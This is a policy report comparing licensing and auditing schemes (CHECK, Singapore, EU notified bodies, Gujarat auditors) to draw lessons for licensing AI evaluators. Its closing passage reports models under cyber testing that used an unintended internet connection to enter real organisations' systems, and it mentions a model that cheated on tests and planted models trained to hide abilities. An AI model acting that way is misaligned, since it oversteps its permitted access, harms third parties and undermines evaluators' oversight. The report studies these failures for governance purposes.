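
Testers used to qualify for CHECK by passing an approved exam from a body such as CREST, a British non-profit, or its competitor The Cyber Scheme. The Cyber Scheme says the exams are meant to test for "a basic grounding in the discipline". One CREST exam covers basic checks for known flaws in common networks, applications and databases. More advanced exams cover either infrastructure or web applications.

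In November 2024 the NCSC replaced the list of approved exams with professional titles from the UK Cyber Security Council, the profession's self-regulatory body. Team leaders needed a title at "Principal" level or above by 31 March 2025, and other team members needed a "Practitioner" title by 31 March 2026, according to CREST's *CHECK Team Leader and Member requirements are changing*.

Exams are still part of the process. According to CREST, passing an advanced exam meets most of the technical requirements for a leader's title, and assessors then judge the candidate's other abilities. Candidates apply through professional bodies such as BCS and submit evidence of their experience, ethics and professional development, according to Pen Test Partners' *What testers need to know about the changes to the CHECK scheme*. Once qualified, they must carry out CHECK tests regularly and keep records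 of their training. Leaders must also attend at least two NCSC classes or events a year.

A professional title should be harder to get by memorising answers, because it also depends on several years of work. However, candidates choose which work to present, and much of a penetration tester's best work is confidential. Requiring years of experience may also delay talented newcomers, who could pass a practical exam long before they qualified for a senior title.

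With two exam providers, candidates have an alternative if one has to suspend an exam. But candidates have a reason to choose whichever exam is easier, and providers that depend on exam fees have a reason to let their exams become easier. The NCSC limits this risk by deciding which exams count.

### The leaked CREST exams

In August 2020, hundreds of files appeared on GitHub and Dropbox, many of them from NCC Group, a leading British testing firm. Some contained multiple-choice questions with answers, and others gave step-by-step guidance. The writer of one file called it a "clone of the app exam so u can pass 1st time", according to Computing's *NCC Group's internal training data*.

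CREST first said the leak did not affect its current exams. On 12 August it told members it had retired the leaked parts between June 2018 and July 2020, according to Vumetric's *CREST we are investigating NCC Group certification cheat sheet scandal* (2020). A few days later it suspended its advanced infrastructure and web application exams for up to a month to review their contents, according to Vumetric's *CREST cancels two UK infosec accreditation exams* (2020).

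Muncaster's *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal* reports that CREST appointed an investigator from outside the security industry. He examined about 400 files, found 25 that caused concern, and interviewed 22 people in confidence. The year-long inquiry concluded that some NCC Group employees and candidates had broken CREST's rules on two occasions between 2012 and 2014. One employee had discussed the exams improperly, and another person had written notes based on them.

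CREST held NCC Group responsible for its employees' conduct and imposed new security and training requirements, but did not expel it. According to NCC Group (2021), the inquiry found no evidence that the company knew about or approved of the breaches, or that any of its candidates gained an unfair advantage.

The finding about unfair advantage is hard to assess. A candidate who used the notes would have had little reason to admit it six years later. The investigator could have compared NCC Group's pass rates with those of other firms, before and after CREST changed the questions. Muncaster mentions interviews and document reviews, but not this comparison. CREST never released the investigator's full report, according to the satirical Pwnie Awards' *CREST*, so outsiders could not check his reasoning.

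CREST took some care over conflicts of interest. Its chair, a director of NCC Group, took no part in the inquiry, and all its members pay the same subscription, whatever their size. But the panel that decided what to do consisted of NCC Group's industry peers, elected by CREST's members. The panellists might have wanted to punish a competitor, or to avoid setting a harsh precedent that could later apply to their own firms. Brian Honan, a security consultant, told Muncaster that the industry needed better ways to hold testers, companies and certification bodies to account.

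Leaked answers can make an exam a worse measure of skill. In a hypothetical example, 60 skilled and 40 unskilled candidates take an exam that 90% of skilled people and 10% of unskilled people pass. Of the 58 who pass, 54 (93%) are skilled. Now suppose half of the unskilled candidates get the answers and pass at the same rate as the skilled ones. The number who pass rises to 74, but only 73% of them are skilled. An employer would learn much less from the certificate, even though the higher pass rate might look like an improvement.

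### How quickly an exam goes out of date

CREST seems to have kept some of its exam material in use for at least three and a half years after candidates wrote it down. The candidates had written their notes by 2014, but CREST did not start retiring the leaked parts until June 2018.

Old exam questions can still test useful skills, because many organisations keep old software for years and knowing how to find a badly configured server is useful on many systems. In CREST's case, the greater danger was that candidates would learn the answers before the skills became obsolete.

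An exam for AI evaluators would face both problems. Some of its content would last, such as how to design a fair comparison, keep full logs and tell whether a model refused a task or was unable to do it, but elicitation methods could change with each new generation of models and tools. No exam for frontier evaluators has a track record comparable to CREST's, so any estimate of the difference is a guess.

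Suppose that 10% of a security exam's remaining useful content goes out of date each year, but 50% of an AI elicitation exam's does. After *t* years, the share still useful is:

share still useful = (1 − yearly loss)^*t*

After three years, about 73% of the security exam would still be useful, but only about 13% of the elicitation exam. To keep at least 73% of the elicitation exam useful, the examiners would have to replace it about every five and a half months.

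Replacing exams frequently is expensive in a small field. If a practical exam cost £500,000 to build, lasted five years and had 500 candidates a year, it would cost £200 per candidate. An exam that cost the same to build but lasted one year and had 100 candidates would cost £5,000 per candidate.

It would be more practical to test the lasting principles once, by exam, and let a regulator judge current elicitation skills from recent work. This would resemble Britain's combination of an exam and a professional title. It would also suit organisations better than a single pass-or-fail exam, because a team could present its joint work.

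Leaked exam material can do more damage in AI evaluation than in penetration testing. A leaked CREST question may help a weak tester to qualify, but it does not make a customer's network look safer. If an exam for AI evaluators used real evaluation tasks and these leaked into a model's training data, the model might give memorised answers, making the evaluation less reliable. Examiners would therefore have to avoid real tasks, even though they would be the most realistic test of a candidate's ability.

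Candidates might also use an AI system to solve the exam. Banning AI tools would make the exam less like the job, since evaluators use them at work, but allowing them would make it harder to judge the candidate's own skill. Examiners could ask candidates to explain why a result might be wrong, but marking explanations takes longer than checking whether a candidate found a hidden string of text.

### Singapore licenses the business

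Singapore passed its Cybersecurity Act in 2018 but delayed the part on licensing for further study and consultation. Since April 2022, businesses have needed a licence to sell penetration tests or to monitor customers' networks for attacks. Existing providers had until October 2022 to apply, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CSA Kicks Off Licensing Framework for Cybersecurity Service Providers* (2022).

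The rule covers companies, freelancers, subcontractors, resellers and foreign firms that sell to customers in Singapore. A company's employees don't need their own licences. People who test without payment and companies that test systems for a related company's own benefit are also exempt. Scanning a system for weaknesses without trying to break in doesn't require a licence either. An equivalent AI law would exempt most developers' internal teams and unpaid researchers.

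The agency chose to license penetration testing partly because testers can gain extensive access to customers' systems and confidential information. It checks whether applicants and their senior managers are "fit and proper", based on factors such as honesty, criminal convictions and financial soundness. Licence holders must record whom they worked for, who did the work, when, and what kind of service they provided, and must keep these records for at least three years.

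Singapore's first licences required no exam, training or minimum experience. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore said in its reply to the *Industry Consultation on the Licensing Framework for Cybersecurity Service Providers* (2022) that it wanted a "light-touch" system with no quality requirements at the outset. Some of the 29 respondents suggested accreditation or compulsory training for staff. Others supported the lighter approach, and some feared that any licence could slow innovation or create too much paperwork.

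The agency required licence holders to use due care and skill, and it can investigate complaints or suspend a licence. But a customer learns little from a licence about how likely the firm is to find a hidden flaw. The check is a better test of whether a firm can be trusted with access. A fit-and-proper rule might therefore make sense for AI evaluators who receive a model without safeguards, even if there is no good exam of their skill.

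A licence originally cost S$1,000 for a business and S$500 for an individual, and lasted two years. A business that did 50 tests a year would have paid S$10 per test, plus the cost of its paperwork. The agency has since extended the licence to five years, which reduces the paperwork.

Singapore is tightening its requirements: after 31 December 2026, businesses and individuals must hold at least a Tier 3 Cyber Trust mark, or an equivalent, when they apply for or renew a licence. According to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Closing Note to the Consultation on the Licensing Framework* (2026), the mark assesses how well a business protects its own people, processes and technology. It is therefore not a measure of skill at penetration testing.

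Some respondents warned that small firms and freelancers would struggle to meet the deadline, partly because certification bodies might not have enough capacity. They suggested a simpler way for small providers to prove their security. The agency promised to study the idea but kept the deadline, arguing that licence holders of every size needed a minimum level of protection.

| | Britain's CHECK scheme | Singapore's licence |
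|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | Those who test certain government systems | Nearly everyone who sells penetration tests |
| Holder | Companies and individual testers | Companies and freelancers |
| Test of skill | Exams and professional titles | None |
| Test of trustworthiness | Security clearance | Fit-and-proper check |
| Check of finished work | The NCSC can review reports | The agency can request records |

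### Effects on quality, supply and price

Neither of the Singapore agency's consultation replies measures whether tests found more weaknesses after licensing began. Since the licence requires no test of skill, any improvement would have to come from excluding dishonest firms, encouraging better records or making firms fear losing their licence. The new security mark may prevent leaks of customers' data, but it is less likely to help testers find flaws.

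The NCSC has much of what it would need to study the quality of CHECK tests, because it can collect reports from before and after the change to professional titles. It could also ask two groups of testers, one with senior titles and one without, to test identical systems with known flaws. Counting the weaknesses in each report would not be enough, since a tester might find fewer because the system was more secure. AI evaluators could run a similar experiment with models that researchers had trained to have hidden abilities.

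Singapore's licence has not left its market short of licensed providers. On 7 August 2026, the official register, *Business Entity Licensee* (2026), listed 405 current penetration-testing licences for businesses, not counting freelancers. But this count overstates the number of competing businesses, because related companies can each hold a licence. For example, ten of the 405 belong to companies with the Ensign InfoSecurity name.

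The count does not show whether licensing increased or reduced supply, because the consultation replies do not include the number of businesses that sold penetration tests before 2022. The count also omits how many skilled testers each business employs, so a large firm and a company with one part-time tester each count once.

The new security requirement should be easier to study. In August, the register listed 331 of the 405 businesses (82%) without a Cyber Trust mark at Tier 3 or above, or an equivalent. Some may have been waiting for a certificate, while others may leave when they have to renew. The agency updates the register weekly, so researchers could track which businesses get the mark and which leave. If small firms leave much more often than large ones, the cost of the mark is a likely reason.

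CHECK probably restricts supply more, because its testers need a security clearance, a title and a job with a member company. The change to titles was less disruptive than a completely new exam would have been, because the advanced exams that existing team leaders had already passed counted towards most of the technical requirement. Other team members also had an extra year to qualify.

There is little evidence on day rates. One advertisement on IT Jobs Watch's *CHECK Team Leader Jobs in the UK excluding London* offered a contractor £500 to £600 a day, but it does not show how much of that was due to CHECK status. A useful comparison would match testers who have CHECK status with others of similar experience and clearances, and adjust for how much each tester finds in a day.

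Singapore's original licence fee was too small to cause a large rise in the price of a test. The security mark could raise prices more, especially for a freelancer with only a few customers to spread its cost across. If many freelancers left the market, larger firms might also charge small customers more. Customers in Singapore would then be paying for better protection of their data, with no direct assurance that testers had become better at finding weaknesses.

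## Certifiers of medical devices in the European Union

After a scandal over breast implants, the European Union adopted a regulation in 2017 that made every organisation certifying medical devices qualify again under stricter rules. Manufacturers were still legally obliged to use these certifiers, but too few had qualified to handle the work when it arrived, and the EU postponed its deadlines several times.

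### What notified bodies do

Manufacturers can sell simple devices such as bandages on their own responsibility. Riskier ones, such as pacemakers, first need a certificate from a notified body. A notified body is usually a private organisation that a national government has designated for the task and notified to the European Commission. The manufacturer chooses the notified body and pays it.

One kind of certificate covers the manufacturer's quality management system, meaning how it designs, makes and monitors its devices. For the riskiest devices, the notified body also examines the design and clinical evidence and issues a product certificate. The work combines something like a compliance audit with a technical assessment, though notified bodies mostly check the manufacturer's test results rather than repeating the tests.

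Only designated organisations, called notified bodies, may issue the certificates, so designation is a licence for the organisation. Individual assessors don't need a licence. Each notified body decides which of its staff are qualified to review which devices, and the authorities check how it decides.

### The PIP scandal

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical grade. By the time French authorities took the implants off the market in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received them. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system and visited its factory, but PIP knew when the inspectors were coming and hid the industrial silicone.

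The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that the rules of the time did not generally require a notified body to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records unless it had evidence of a problem. Better-qualified inspectors might also have missed the fraud at PIP, a breast-implant maker, because the company controlled what they saw. A surprise visit or a check of its silicone purchases would have been more likely to expose the fraud.

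The EU tightened its checks on notified bodies under the old law, years before it asked them all to qualify again. In 2013 the Commission told notified bodies to make unannounced visits, and officials from several countries began to inspect the notified bodies together. The number of notified bodies fell from roughly 80 to about 60 by 2017.

### Qualifying again

The Medical Device Regulation came into force in May 2017 and gave notified bodies no credit for their old designations. Each one had to show that it had:

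- independence from manufacturers, including a ban on giving them consultancy
- enough permanent staff, including people with clinical expertise
- written criteria for authorising each assessor to review particular types of device
- procedures for yearly checks on manufacturers and for a surprise visit at least every five years
- adequate finances and liability insurance

An applicant submitted its documents to its national authority for review. The authority then visited the applicant with a team, normally one Commission official and two experts from other countries. The applicant had to correct any failings before a committee of all the member states gave its opinion.

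Certifiers could apply for designation from November 2017, and the British company BSI became the first to receive it in January 2019, about 14 months later. By May 2021, when the regulation began to apply to manufacturers, only about 20 notified bodies had qualified. The FRONTIER Act's 180 days for writing licensing rules would cover only the stage before applications open.

The most detailed figures since then come from surveys for the Commission, published in the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026). The numbers of applications and certificates below are running totals under the Medical Device Regulation. From 2023, the count of notified bodies includes any that certify only diagnostic tests, which fall under a separate regulation.

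| | Notified bodies | Applications | Certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | About 20 | 2,721 | 340 |
| March 2023 | 39 | 10,818 | 2,951 |
| June 2024 | 50 | 25,987 | 8,900 |
| February 2026 | 53 | 32,898 | 18,010 |

In 2026, the number of notified bodies was still slightly below its 2017 level, partly because the EU stopped recognising British ones after Brexit. Manufacturers also could not choose freely among the 53, since each designation covers only certain types of device. Notified bodies most often refuse applications because they fall outside the body's designation.

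### The queue and the wait

The gap between applications and certificates in the table overstates the queue, because 9,724 of the applications made by February 2026 were for changes to certificates that manufacturers already held. The other 23,200 or so applications had led to about 9,700 first-time certificates and 989 refusals, which would leave roughly 12,500 open. The true number could be lower, because some manufacturers withdrew, or higher, because one application can lead to several certificates.

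After signing a contract, a manufacturer usually waits more than a year for a certificate. Of the notified bodies that had issued a certificate for a quality system alone, 62% took 13 to 18 months and 30% took 6 to 12 months. When the manufacturer also needed a product certificate, 51% took 13 to 18 months and 41% took longer. These waits were no shorter overall than in the survey released in August 2025, which IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications* summarises.

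Manufacturers cause much of the delay. IPN reports that they accounted for 58% of certification time. In February 2026, 38 of the 52 notified bodies said half or fewer of the files they received were complete. In its previous survey, with data to December 2025, the Austrian National Public Health Institute found that 48 of the 52 had clients who asked to submit their technical files late. Manufacturers were learning the new rules too, so some of the delay would have happened even with plenty of assessors.

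Notified bodies now seem to have some spare capacity. In December 2025, 92% of notified bodies for medical devices were taking new clients. Staff numbers have fallen because there is less work, according to RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*.

### Fees and withdrawn devices

Good data on fees are scarce. Only 16 of the 53 notified bodies have a monitoring system that can supply figures on the cost of certification. Amand-Eeckhout (2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation found the rules had caused unnecessary costs and delayed patients' access to devices. But those costs include manufacturers' own spending on clinical studies and paperwork. Under the price rule described earlier, fees should have risen most in the first years, when manufacturers had to buy certificates and new notified bodies could not enter quickly.

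A fixed cost is hardest to recover on a device that few patients need. If a certificate costs €200,000 and lasts five years, it adds €400 to the cost of each device for a manufacturer that sells 100 a year, but only €0.40 for one that sells 100,000. Devices for children and for people with rare diseases are therefore the most likely to disappear from the market.

In a 2022 survey by MedTech Europe, the manufacturers' association, about half of the companies planned to drop some of their devices. The survey covered plans rather than actual withdrawals, and the association was campaigning for looser rules. Some companies would have dropped ageing products anyway. The European Parliament nevertheless accepted in October 2024 that problems with the new rules had led to shortages, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*.

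### Moving the deadlines

The regulation was due to apply to manufacturers from May 2020, but the EU delayed it by a year because of the pandemic. Devices with certificates under the old rules could stay on sale until those certificates expired, or until May 2024 at the latest. Many manufacturers renewed their old certificates shortly before the new rules began. As a result, about 17,000 of some 23,000 old certificates were due to expire in the first five months of 2024.

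Notified bodies could not have replaced the old certificates in time, so in 2023 the EU extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others. It later gave diagnostic tests more time too. By June 2024, notified bodies had issued only about 5,600 first-time certificates under the new regulation, though one new certificate can replace several old ones. A&O Shearman's *Medical devices* attributes the repeated extensions to notified bodies' lack of capacity.

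To qualify for the 2023 extension, a manufacturer had to apply for a new certificate by May 2024 and sign a contract with a notified body by September 2024. Manufacturers signed about 400 contracts a month in the year before February 2024, and almost 700 a month from then until October. The figure then fell below 200 a month, partly because some notified bodies changed how they count. The intermediate deadlines made companies act, but many then slowed down again.

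At the end of 2025, 22 of the 52 notified bodies said that fewer than a quarter of their clients with old certificates had finished moving their devices to the new rules. If the rest wait until 2027 and 2028, they could create another rush, just after notified bodies have cut their staff.

### The reform proposed in 2025

On 16 December 2025, the Commission proposed to simplify the regulation. Certificates would no longer expire after five years, and notified bodies would carry out periodic reviews based on risk, according to Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025). Some software and reusable surgical instruments would move into lower risk classes, and devices in the lowest classes would not need a notified body, according to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 Proposal to Simplify the Medical and In Vitro Diagnostic* (2025). Both changes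 would ease the shortage by reducing the amount of assessment, without adding assessors.

A separate draft regulation would harmonise notified bodies' timelines and make their quotations and costs more transparent, according to Reed Smith's *EU proposes to simplify medical devices rules*. This could help manufacturers compare prices and researchers find out what certification costs.

The European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on the proposal on 3 December 2026, by 28 votes to 3 with 6 abstentions, Calea Europeană reports. The committee wants notified bodies to rely more on earlier assessments, including those from other countries, and to halve the fees they charge small companies for devices for children and rare diseases. The full Parliament is due to vote between 14 and 17 December, after which it can start negotiating with the member states.

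### Did the assessments get better?

There is only weak evidence that changes in the work of notified bodies made devices safer. The Commission's evaluation found that the new rules had strengthened safety, according to Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Proposes Simplifying the Rules on EU Medical and In Vitro*. But the rules also required manufacturers to provide more clinical evidence and to monitor devices more closely after sale, so devices could have become safer even if notified bodies worked exactly as before.

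Notified bodies have refused about 3% of applications, but this rate is a poor measure of their rigour because most refusals were for administrative reasons, such as missing documents. Counts of injuries and faults are also hard to compare over time, because stricter reporting rules can raise the counts even while devices are becoming safer.

Undercover tests would be more informative. In 2014 a Dutch television reporter presented the net from a bag of mandarin oranges as a surgical mesh, and three notified bodies indicated that they would probably approve it. Regulators could now send notified bodies fictitious files with serious flaws and count how many flaws the bodies catch. They could also compare, for similar devices, notified bodies that qualified early with those that qualified late. Without such evidence, the effects on supply are much better established than any improvement in quality.

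### How the order of events caused the shortage

Stricter requirements might not have caused a shortage without three other conditions. Manufacturers had to buy certificates, authorities took more than a year to approve each notified body, and most old certificates were due to expire at about the same time. The queue would have been shorter if any one of these had been different.

An invented example shows how much the timing matters. Suppose a law requires outside assessments of 20 AI models. A regulator licenses one organisation at the start and another every four months, and each can do four assessments a year. Together they can finish 8 assessments in 12 months, 13 in 16 months and all 20 in 20 months. A single deadline at 12 months would leave 12 models without an assessment. If 8 models were due at 12 months, 5 more at 16 and the last 7 at 20, the same organisations could assess them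 all on time.

Moving the common deadline to 20 months might not work on its own. If every developer waited until month 16 to start, the five organisations licensed by then could finish only six assessments by the deadline. Intermediate deadlines for signing a contract and handing over documents would help, as they did in Europe.

Provisional licences are another option. If five existing organisations could work from the first day while the regulator reviewed them, they could finish all twenty assessments within a year. A poor assessor would stay in business longer, but the regulator could inspect provisional licence holders' work in the meantime and set a deadline for them to apply for a full licence.

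The FRONTIER Act partly avoids Europe's mistake because the duty it places on developers begins only after the first assessor is licensed. But that one licence would trigger the duty for every very large developer. A safer rule would trigger it for each group of developers once the licensed assessors had enough staff for that group.

AI regulators would also find it harder to correct a mistake by extending the deadline. Most of the devices waiting for new European certificates had been in use for years, so doctors already knew something about their risks, whereas a new frontier model has no such record. If no licensed assessor is free, the government must either delay the model's release or allow it without the assessment the law was meant to guarantee.

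## Pollution auditors in Gujarat: who pays the auditor

European manufacturers choose and pay the organisations that certify their medical devices, as American companies do with their auditors. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested having someone else choose and pay the auditor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that auditors with a government credential often reported false pollution readings for the plants that hired them. Changing how auditors were assigned, paid and supervised eliminated most of the false readings.

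### The credential the auditors already held

In 1995, farmers sued the state government for failing to stop the dumping of industrial waste and sewage into an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). In response, the Gujarat High Court ordered highly polluting plants to have a yearly audit by an outside firm. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution in the plant's air and waste water, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator.

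Only auditors certified by the regulator could do this work, so the certificate was a licence. It covered audit teams and the firms that employed them. Each team had four members with degrees in engineering, chemistry or biology, and at least two of them needed a year's experience in environmental management. Teams had to renew their certification every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could withdraw the certificate of an auditor who filed an inaccurate report.

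These rules were stricter than those Illinois has set for AI auditors, yet the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). Plants that disclosed what they paid reported an average of 24,000 rupees, but a full audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements.

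In Gujarat, competition to sell favourable reports pushed the price of an audit below the cost of doing the work, although economists usually expect a licence to raise prices. The licence did not make auditors honest. It may have kept out some incompetent people, but the study could not test this because it had no unlicensed auditors for comparison.

### How the experiment worked

The researchers studied 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly chose 233 plants for a new audit system in 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 stayed in the old one. The new system had four parts:

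- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the report showed.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

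Auditors knew that a college might check their work. The colleges were certified to audit a different class of plant, so they did not compete with the firms they checked. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced visits to a sample of plants in the old system, which let the researchers compare auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups.

### Fewer false reports and less pollution

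| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Average or fixed fee | 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Readings that falsely showed compliance | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' dust and soot readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' dust and soot readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for dust and soot, usually by a small margin, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Across all pollutants, the new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80% and the average gap between the auditors' readings and the colleges' higher ones by about 70%. The remaining cluster of readings just below the limit suggests that some auditors were still making them up.

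Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, including 15 in the second year. Under the new system, these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a pollutant was within its limit. Differences between firms in skill or qualifications cannot explain this, because each firm held the same certificate in both systems.

Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants in the old system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers limit the influence of the highest readings.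 J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives the reduction as 28%.

After audits became more accurate, the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This fits the way the regulator punished violations, because a bad report had serious consequences mainly for the dirtiest plants. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was only slightly over.

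The higher fee does not seem to have reduced the supply of auditors, since more volunteered for the new system than it needed. The fee was 88% above the old average, but it paid for measurements that auditors had often skipped, so the price of a complete audit may have risen very little. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant, including repeat checks and pollution controls, and brought benefits worth about $7,300.

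### Which part made the difference?

The experiment cannot separate the effects of the four parts, because every plant in the new system received all four. The sample was too small to test each part on its own.

The evidence about the bonus is weaker. When the bonus began, at the start of the second year, the pollution that auditors reported in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one, but something else might have changed at the same time. The repeat checks may also have had a separate effect, since auditors in the old system reported more accurately after a college had recently checked one of their clients.

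Duflo and colleagues also argued that the parts of the reform depended on one another. Without repeat checks, an auditor could take a bribe on top of the higher fee. Without random assignment, an auditor known for leniency would still attract clients. And a randomly assigned auditor would still have a reason to skip measurements if the fee did not cover the cost of taking them.

Italy provides evidence on random assignment without the other parts of the Gujarat experiment. In *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, Vannutelli (2022) studied the accountants who audit Italian municipalities. Mayors in effect chose their own auditors until December 2012, when a reform began replacing this with a random draw. The rules on pay stayed the same. Each municipality switched when its current auditor's term ended, so Vannutelli could compare early switchers with later ones.

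After the switch, municipalities increased their debt repayments by 9% and their budget surpluses by 8%, mainly by collecting more property tax. The results were stronger where auditors had probably been closest to the mayor. These figures measure the municipalities' finances rather than how accurate the audits were, and the auditors also gave advice. The National Court of Auditors already reviewed their reports, so the draw was not the only check on their work.

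The reform also brought almost 14,000 new auditors onto the list, about 60% of the pool. Random assignment can therefore increase supply if qualified people previously lacked the right connections. But Italy had more than 150,000 accountants who could apply, and frontier AI evaluation has no such reserve.

### Adopted without the repeat checks

Gujarat's regulator introduced random assignment and fixed fees for auditors across the state in January 2015. Software now assigns the auditor, so officials cannot choose a lenient one. According to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, the auditors' work would also be double-checked.

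According to 3ie, however, officials in 2019 were still reading the reports themselves instead of having anyone repeat the measurements. A lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may explain this. The statewide system therefore lacked the tested package's repeat checks and the accuracy bonus that depended on them, so it may have reduced false reports by much less than 80%.

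Two other Indian states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered similar reforms but did not adopt them. Organisations that lose the right to choose their auditors have a reason to want it back. In Italy, large municipalities regained the right to choose the head of their audit committee in 2019.

In August 2025, India published national rules that combine random assignment of auditors with a credential. Auditors must be certified and must register, either as individuals or as firms with at least two certified auditors, according to TaxTMI. A designated agency will monitor their performance, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. The credential may not amount to a licence, because Enviliance expects authorities to give registered auditors priority, which could leave some work for unregistered ones (*India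 Publishes Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to Certify Third-Party Auditors*).

### Assigning and paying AI evaluators

Raji and colleagues concluded that having a regulator choose AI auditors, or paying them from a central fund, could bring significant benefits. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) proposes giving early access to a group of auditors whom the developer did not select. Anthropic's framework includes random assignment and pooled funding. By contrast, Brundage and colleagues note that the AEF-1 standard requires evaluators to disclose financial dependence. Disclosure alone still leaves the developer free to choose a lenient evaluator.

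A random draw works best with many qualified candidates. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 firms worked in the two systems. If only two organisations can test a model for biological risks, each will expect to work with the same developer again, and one that also sells the developer other services may want to stay on good terms with it. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) adds that public appointment could cause delays and restrict supply, and that private auditors may get less access than a public body would.

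Random assignment may also lose useful knowledge. In a later summary of the Italian study, Vannutelli reported that the reform worked better where auditors had more expertise, and suggested a possible trade-off between avoiding bias and having well-informed auditors. An evaluator who tested a developer's previous model already knows its tools and staff. One solution is to assign evaluators at random for more than a year at a time, which Duflo and colleagues thought might be better in fields where getting to know a client is expensive.

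The Gujarat auditors already knew how to measure pollution and mostly needed a reason to do it honestly. Evaluators of AI models may be honest and still fail to find a dangerous ability. Changing who pays them would encourage them to be honest and work harder, but would not by itself give them more skill, time or access.

### Why a hidden ability is harder to check

A college could measure the same pollutant at the same place a few days after the auditor. If the two readings were very different, the auditor had probably made a mistake or lied. A second evaluation of an AI model is less informative. It can show that the first team missed a dangerous ability, but if it finds nothing, both teams may have missed one.

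Suppose one model in five has a dangerous ability, and a careful second team finds it 80% of the time. A dishonest evaluator does no testing and reports that every model is safe. A second evaluation would contradict this evaluator's reports 16% of the time (0.2 × 0.8). If the regulator repeated one evaluation in five, as in Gujarat, it would contradict only about 3% of the reports.

A bonus for agreeing with the second team could also reward poor work, because two teams that both stopped early would agree. In one respect, though, AI evaluations are easier to repeat than emissions tests, because a developer can keep the exact version of a model that the first team tested, while emissions change from day to day.

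### What a repeat AI evaluation would need

A second team could check the first team's work at three depths. The staffing figures below are rough guesses and assume that the original evaluation took four people six weeks, or 24 person-weeks.

| Type of check | What the second team does | What it needs | Person-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Reads the logs and scores a sample of answers again | Full logs, test questions and scoring rules | 2 |
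| Rerun | Repeats the same tests with the same settings | The same version of the model, the first team's software and computing power | 4 |
| New elicitation | Tries its own prompts, tools and extra training | The model without safeguards, specialists and more computing power | 24 or more |

Checking records would quickly expose an evaluator who had done no testing, which is close to what went wrong in Gujarat. Rerunning the evaluation could also find software errors and results that depended on chance. Neither check would reliably reveal an ability that the original method was too weak to find. That requires new elicitation, which costs at least as much as the first evaluation and uses the same scarce experts.

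Checking every evaluation's records and repeating the elicitation for one in five would add an average of 6.8 person-weeks (2 + 0.2 × 24), or about 28%, to the staff time per evaluation. The second team would also need secure facilities and, for some tests, security clearances. A government institute could do this work without competing for the evaluators' clients, much as the engineering colleges did.

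A regulator could also test evaluators on models with known abilities. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal in which the person who hires an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. For AI, researchers could train a model to hide a particular ability and give it to evaluators as if it were an ordinary model. An evaluator who usually finds half of these hidden abilities would have about a 5% chance of finding at least eight out of ten. Because the regulator would know the right answer, it could pay a bonus for accuracy. But evaluators might recognise the planted models, and an ability that researchers deliberately hid may be easier or harder to find than one that arose during ordinary training.

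## Evaluation failures of 2025 and 2026, tested against a licence

Several evaluations of frontier models went wrong in 2025 and 2026. Models under test entered the computer systems of real organisations, widely used tests contained faulty questions, and evaluators disagreed about how to score a model that cheated. Other evaluators had too little time or expertise to find everything they were looking for. An exam for individual evaluators would have prevented few of these failures, though inspecting the test environment would have prevented more. The proposed licences would not have covered most of the people involved.

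### One faulty set-up, four developers

The company Irregular tests models' cyber skills by asking them to break into simulated networks. In 2026, some of its test machines had an internet connection that they should not have had. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google used the connection to enter real organisations' systems.

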